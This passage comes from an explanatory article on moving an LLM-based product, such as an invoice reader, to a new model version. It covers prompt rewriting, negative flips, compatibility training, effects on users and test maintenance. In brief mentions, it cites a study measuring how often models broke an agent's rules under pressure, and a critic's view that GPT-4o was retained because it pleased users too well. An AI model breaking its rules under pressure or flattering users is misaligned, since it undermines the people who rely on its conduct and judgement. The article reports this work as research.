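Once the developers have removed that setting, they may find that the new model puts a sentence before some of its JSON and fills in missing dates. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair of this kind at Tursio, a company whose search software turns questions about business data into database queries. Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon retired that model too, with three months' notice,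 and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

With the original prompts, all of Tursio's tests passed on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The drops are small, but the software makes 33 model calls for an average question, and an error in any of them could make the answer wrong. Both new models produced column names that didn't exist and treated a column named TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort the results when someone asked about the "last three months". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned messages that Tursio's software couldn't read.

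OpenAI had warned in its prompting guide that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers less about what the developer wants. Tursio's old prompt for extracting filters was a few short instructions with examples. The new one specifies the exact output format, lists rules for column names and values, and defines what to return if the question contains no filter. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, all the tests passed on GPT-4.1.

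Tursio also collected 110 easy, moderate and hard questions from its customers' past use, as a separate set for trying out new models. Its procedure now has five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and find the tasks that fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Consult the provider's prompting guide for the changes that the new model needs.
4. Run the questions again, and repeat the rewriting until all of them pass.
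5. Run the regression tests for the current product. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. Anthropic's notice period is also about a couple of months, so a firm migrating for the first time should start on the day the notice arrives.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the rewritten prompts would work on new questions, because the engineers had seen the failures when they rewrote them and the paper doesn't report a score on questions they had kept aside. The later migrations may also have been faster because the team had more practice. The invoice firm can run a better test by setting aside recent invoices that nobody looks at while revising the prompt, then testing the finished version on them once.

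Newer studies disagree on how well a prompt written for one model works on another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that four models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts optimised for other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, improved from 14.49% to 17.59% with a prompt from a weaker model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut the worked examples in a prompt down to the minimum that one model needed, then tested the result on five others. The versions cut down for a small Gemma model met the requirements 96.7% of the time, but those for a Qwen model at temperature zero didn't work on any of the other five. Shortening a prompt to exactly what the current model needs saves tokens but may therefore be risky.

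Part of the reason may be that models use different parts of the same prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time to see how the answer's probability changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, but the figure was only 45% for the effects of removing a sentence. A sentence that hardly affected the old model's answers could therefore strongly affect the new model's.

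More detailed prompts are not always safer. Yu and colleagues found that in the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 11.5% of grades went from right to wrong with the list of questions, compared with 28.0% with the direct prompt. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the direct prompt did better, with 4.8% of grades going from right to wrong, compared with 11.5% for the list. They suspect that explicit rules help when a model's judgement has changed a lot, but that each extra step is another place where a small change can alter the result.

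### When a new prompt isn't enough

If Opus 5.5 still misreads one supplier's invoices after all the prompt changes, the firm could keep sending those invoices to Opus 4.5. This is more precise than the automatic rerouting that Sheng and Lu tried, which caught at most 40.0% of the negative flips in the three examples they discuss. But either method works only until the old model is retired. After 22 January, the supplier's invoices would have to go to the clerk or to another model.

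A second model supplier is a longer-lasting solution, and the only one of these that would have helped with the withdrawal in June. The firm would run its suite on another company's model, adjust a copy of the prompt for it, and send it a few invoices each week to check that the connection still works. Average performance may not differ much. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often three models kept to an agent's rules after pressure to break them, and the rates were 97.1% for Gemma, 94.5% for DeepSeek and 93.8% for GLM. Models with similar averages can still break different rules, so the substitute may fail a suite that the first model passed. The firm must also be willing to share its suppliers' data with another company.

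Firms that train their own versions of a model can also train the new version to keep getting right what the old one got right. Developers commonly add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, to a large open model, and train a new adapter when a new base model comes out. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, train that new adapter further, token by token. They move its probabilities towards those of the new model when it predicts the right token, and otherwise towards those of the old model, which may have got it right.

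In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips on a multiple-choice test of everyday situations from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, a fall of about 40%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which accounts for part of that fall because a more accurate model makes fewer errors overall. But total errors fell by only 24%, so the method seems to specifically help preserve answers the old model got right.

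The method helps much less when the new model is far better than the old one. For Microsoft's update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, negative flips on multiple-choice tests fell by only 1% to 5%. Phi 1 solved just 3.4% of school mathematics problems, and copying from it lowered the new model's accuracy on them from 30.0% to 27.0%. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility may not be worthwhile in such cases, and warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases.

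Researchers have since pursued the same aim in other settings. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the old categories outscored the others, so that a small shift is less likely to overturn a correct answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers models that learn to decline questions they can't answer. It keeps one model for the answers and adds a veto, with a threshold that limits how many correct answers the veto blocks. An invoice reader could use a similar rule to decide when to leave a faint date for the clerk to read.

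The invoice firm can't use MUSCLE on Opus 5.5 because it can't access the model's weights. Models fine-tuned through a provider can still be retired. OpenAI shuts them down together with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-service fine-tuning won't be able to start new training jobs.

### The people who use the product

An update can pass every test and still make the work of the person using the product worse. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating an AI system to be more accurate can lower the combined performance of the system and its user.

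Suppose the old reader gets 40 of the month's 1,000 invoices wrong, all from two suppliers whose invoices the clerk always checks, so she corrects them all. The new reader gets 20 wrong, but they come from suppliers she stopped checking months ago. The reader's accuracy has risen from 96% to 98%, but the accounts now contain 20 wrong invoices instead of none.

Echterhoff and colleagues add that consistency has some value even when both versions are wrong, because people find ways to cope with familiar mistakes. If the old reader always left out one supplier's discount, the clerk knows to subtract it. If the new reader subtracts it twice, her usual correction makes the total more wrong.

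In the same year as Bansal's study, Microsoft researchers published guidelines for human-AI interaction that advise designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system and to tell users when its abilities change. A general announcement of "improved accuracy" would be useless to the clerk, or even harmful, since it might lead her to check less. She needs a list of the suppliers whose results changed in the tests, with an example of each new kind of error. The firm could also ask her to check every invoice for the first two weeks, so that she learns how the new version behaves before she relies on it.

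Some users object to losing a model even if its replacement does better on tests. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* describes a passionate movement to preserve it. One critic in the article argued that people resisted the model's retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them, and saw this as a problem. That may be true of some users, but the others weren't necessarily wrong about what suited them. A writer who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from one model loses some of the benefit of that practice when the model goes. Product teams can make the change easier by letting people use both versions for a while, if the provider's schedule allows it.

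### What all this costs

Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks argue in *AI Assurance* (2026) that teams must maintain test sets as carefully as the software itself. For the invoice firm, that means adding new suppliers and layouts, removing invoices that no longer resemble current ones, and correcting mistakes in its answer key. The clerk's past entries are a ready starting point, though they contain her own errors. The firm should also keep the tests in its own files, because a provider may close the tool that stores them. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals tool, in which customers could store and run such tests, and told them to move to other software.

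Adapting prompts may take more work than testing. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) expect a change of model to need as much prompt work as a new application. This is a judgement by a team at IBM Japan, not a measurement, and Tursio's two weeks suggest that the work shrinks with practice. Ueno and colleagues also had a model write the prompts, but they were not significantly better than the ones people wrote.

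A strict gate also delays improvements. If Opus 5.5 would cut faulty invoices from 4% to 2%, each month of delay would leave the clerk 20 extra invoices to correct, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. But if the firm switched without testing and the accounting software rejected every answer for one day, she would have to type in about 33 invoices, which takes 133 minutes. The firm would therefore lose less time by waiting a month than by having one such day. A company that sells a programming assistant may decide differently, because models improve so quickly at programming that its customers might leave while it waits.

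The firm can also choose how often to migrate. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. At two weeks per migration, adopting every version would have taken ten weeks of work in about a year, while going straight to Opus 5.5 takes two. The larger jump may bring more changes at once, but it is probably the better choice for a reader that already works well. A sensible compromise is to run the suite on every new version, which is mostly automatic, and do the prompt work only when the new version is clearly better or the old one is about to retire.

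Because the old model is being retired, the firm also can't stay on it indefinitely if Opus 5.5 keeps failing the gate. By 22 January, it will need a model that passes, a narrower task for the model it has, or a clerk with more time. It should therefore test two or three candidates from the start, not just the one its provider recommends.

### A description of the invoice reader

Suppose the firm changes its prompt during the last week of November, and Opus 5.5 then meets all the conditions in the suite. The firm next tests the finished product once on 400 invoices it had set aside. The results let it replace the provider's phrase about extracting information from documents with its own description.

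| | Invoice reader, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task | Extracts supplier, invoice number, dates, line items, tax and total. The firm's software takes the bank account from its records and stops the payment if the invoice shows a different one. |
| Model | claude-opus-5-5, called directly through Anthropic's API |
| Harness | Prompt version 8, PDF pages sent as images, medium effort, no tools, automatic check for valid JSON |
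| Test set | 400 invoices from November 2026, from 62 suppliers, in English and German, up to ten pages long. Nobody used them to write the prompt. |
| Error rate | 8 of 400 invoices (2.0%) had at least one wrong field: five had a wrong date, two a missing line and one a wrong total. The plausible range is 1% to 4%, or wider if errors cluster by supplier. |
| Refusals | 1 of 40 invoices for laboratory supplies, in the regression suite |
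| Outside the tested range | Handwriting, other languages and invoices of more than ten pages, which go to the clerk |
| Substitute | A second company's model with its own prompt, 3.5% faulty on the same 400 invoices |
| Retest if | The model, prompt, effort setting or PDF handling changes; Anthropic reports a change to its filters or image processing; the firm adds a language; or the clerk corrects 12 or more invoices in a week |
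| Retest by | 4 June 2027, or as soon as Anthropic announces a retirement date |

The firm can't be sure that the true error rate is below its limit of 3%, so after the first two weeks the clerk should keep checking a sample of invoices, as well as all the large payments. The limit of 12 corrections a week applies while she checks everything. With about 250 invoices a week and an error rate of 2%, she would expect to correct five. If the errors are independent, 12 or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 180. Once she checks only a sample, the firm has to lower the limit of 12 in proportion, or a real decline in accuracy could go unnoticed for months.
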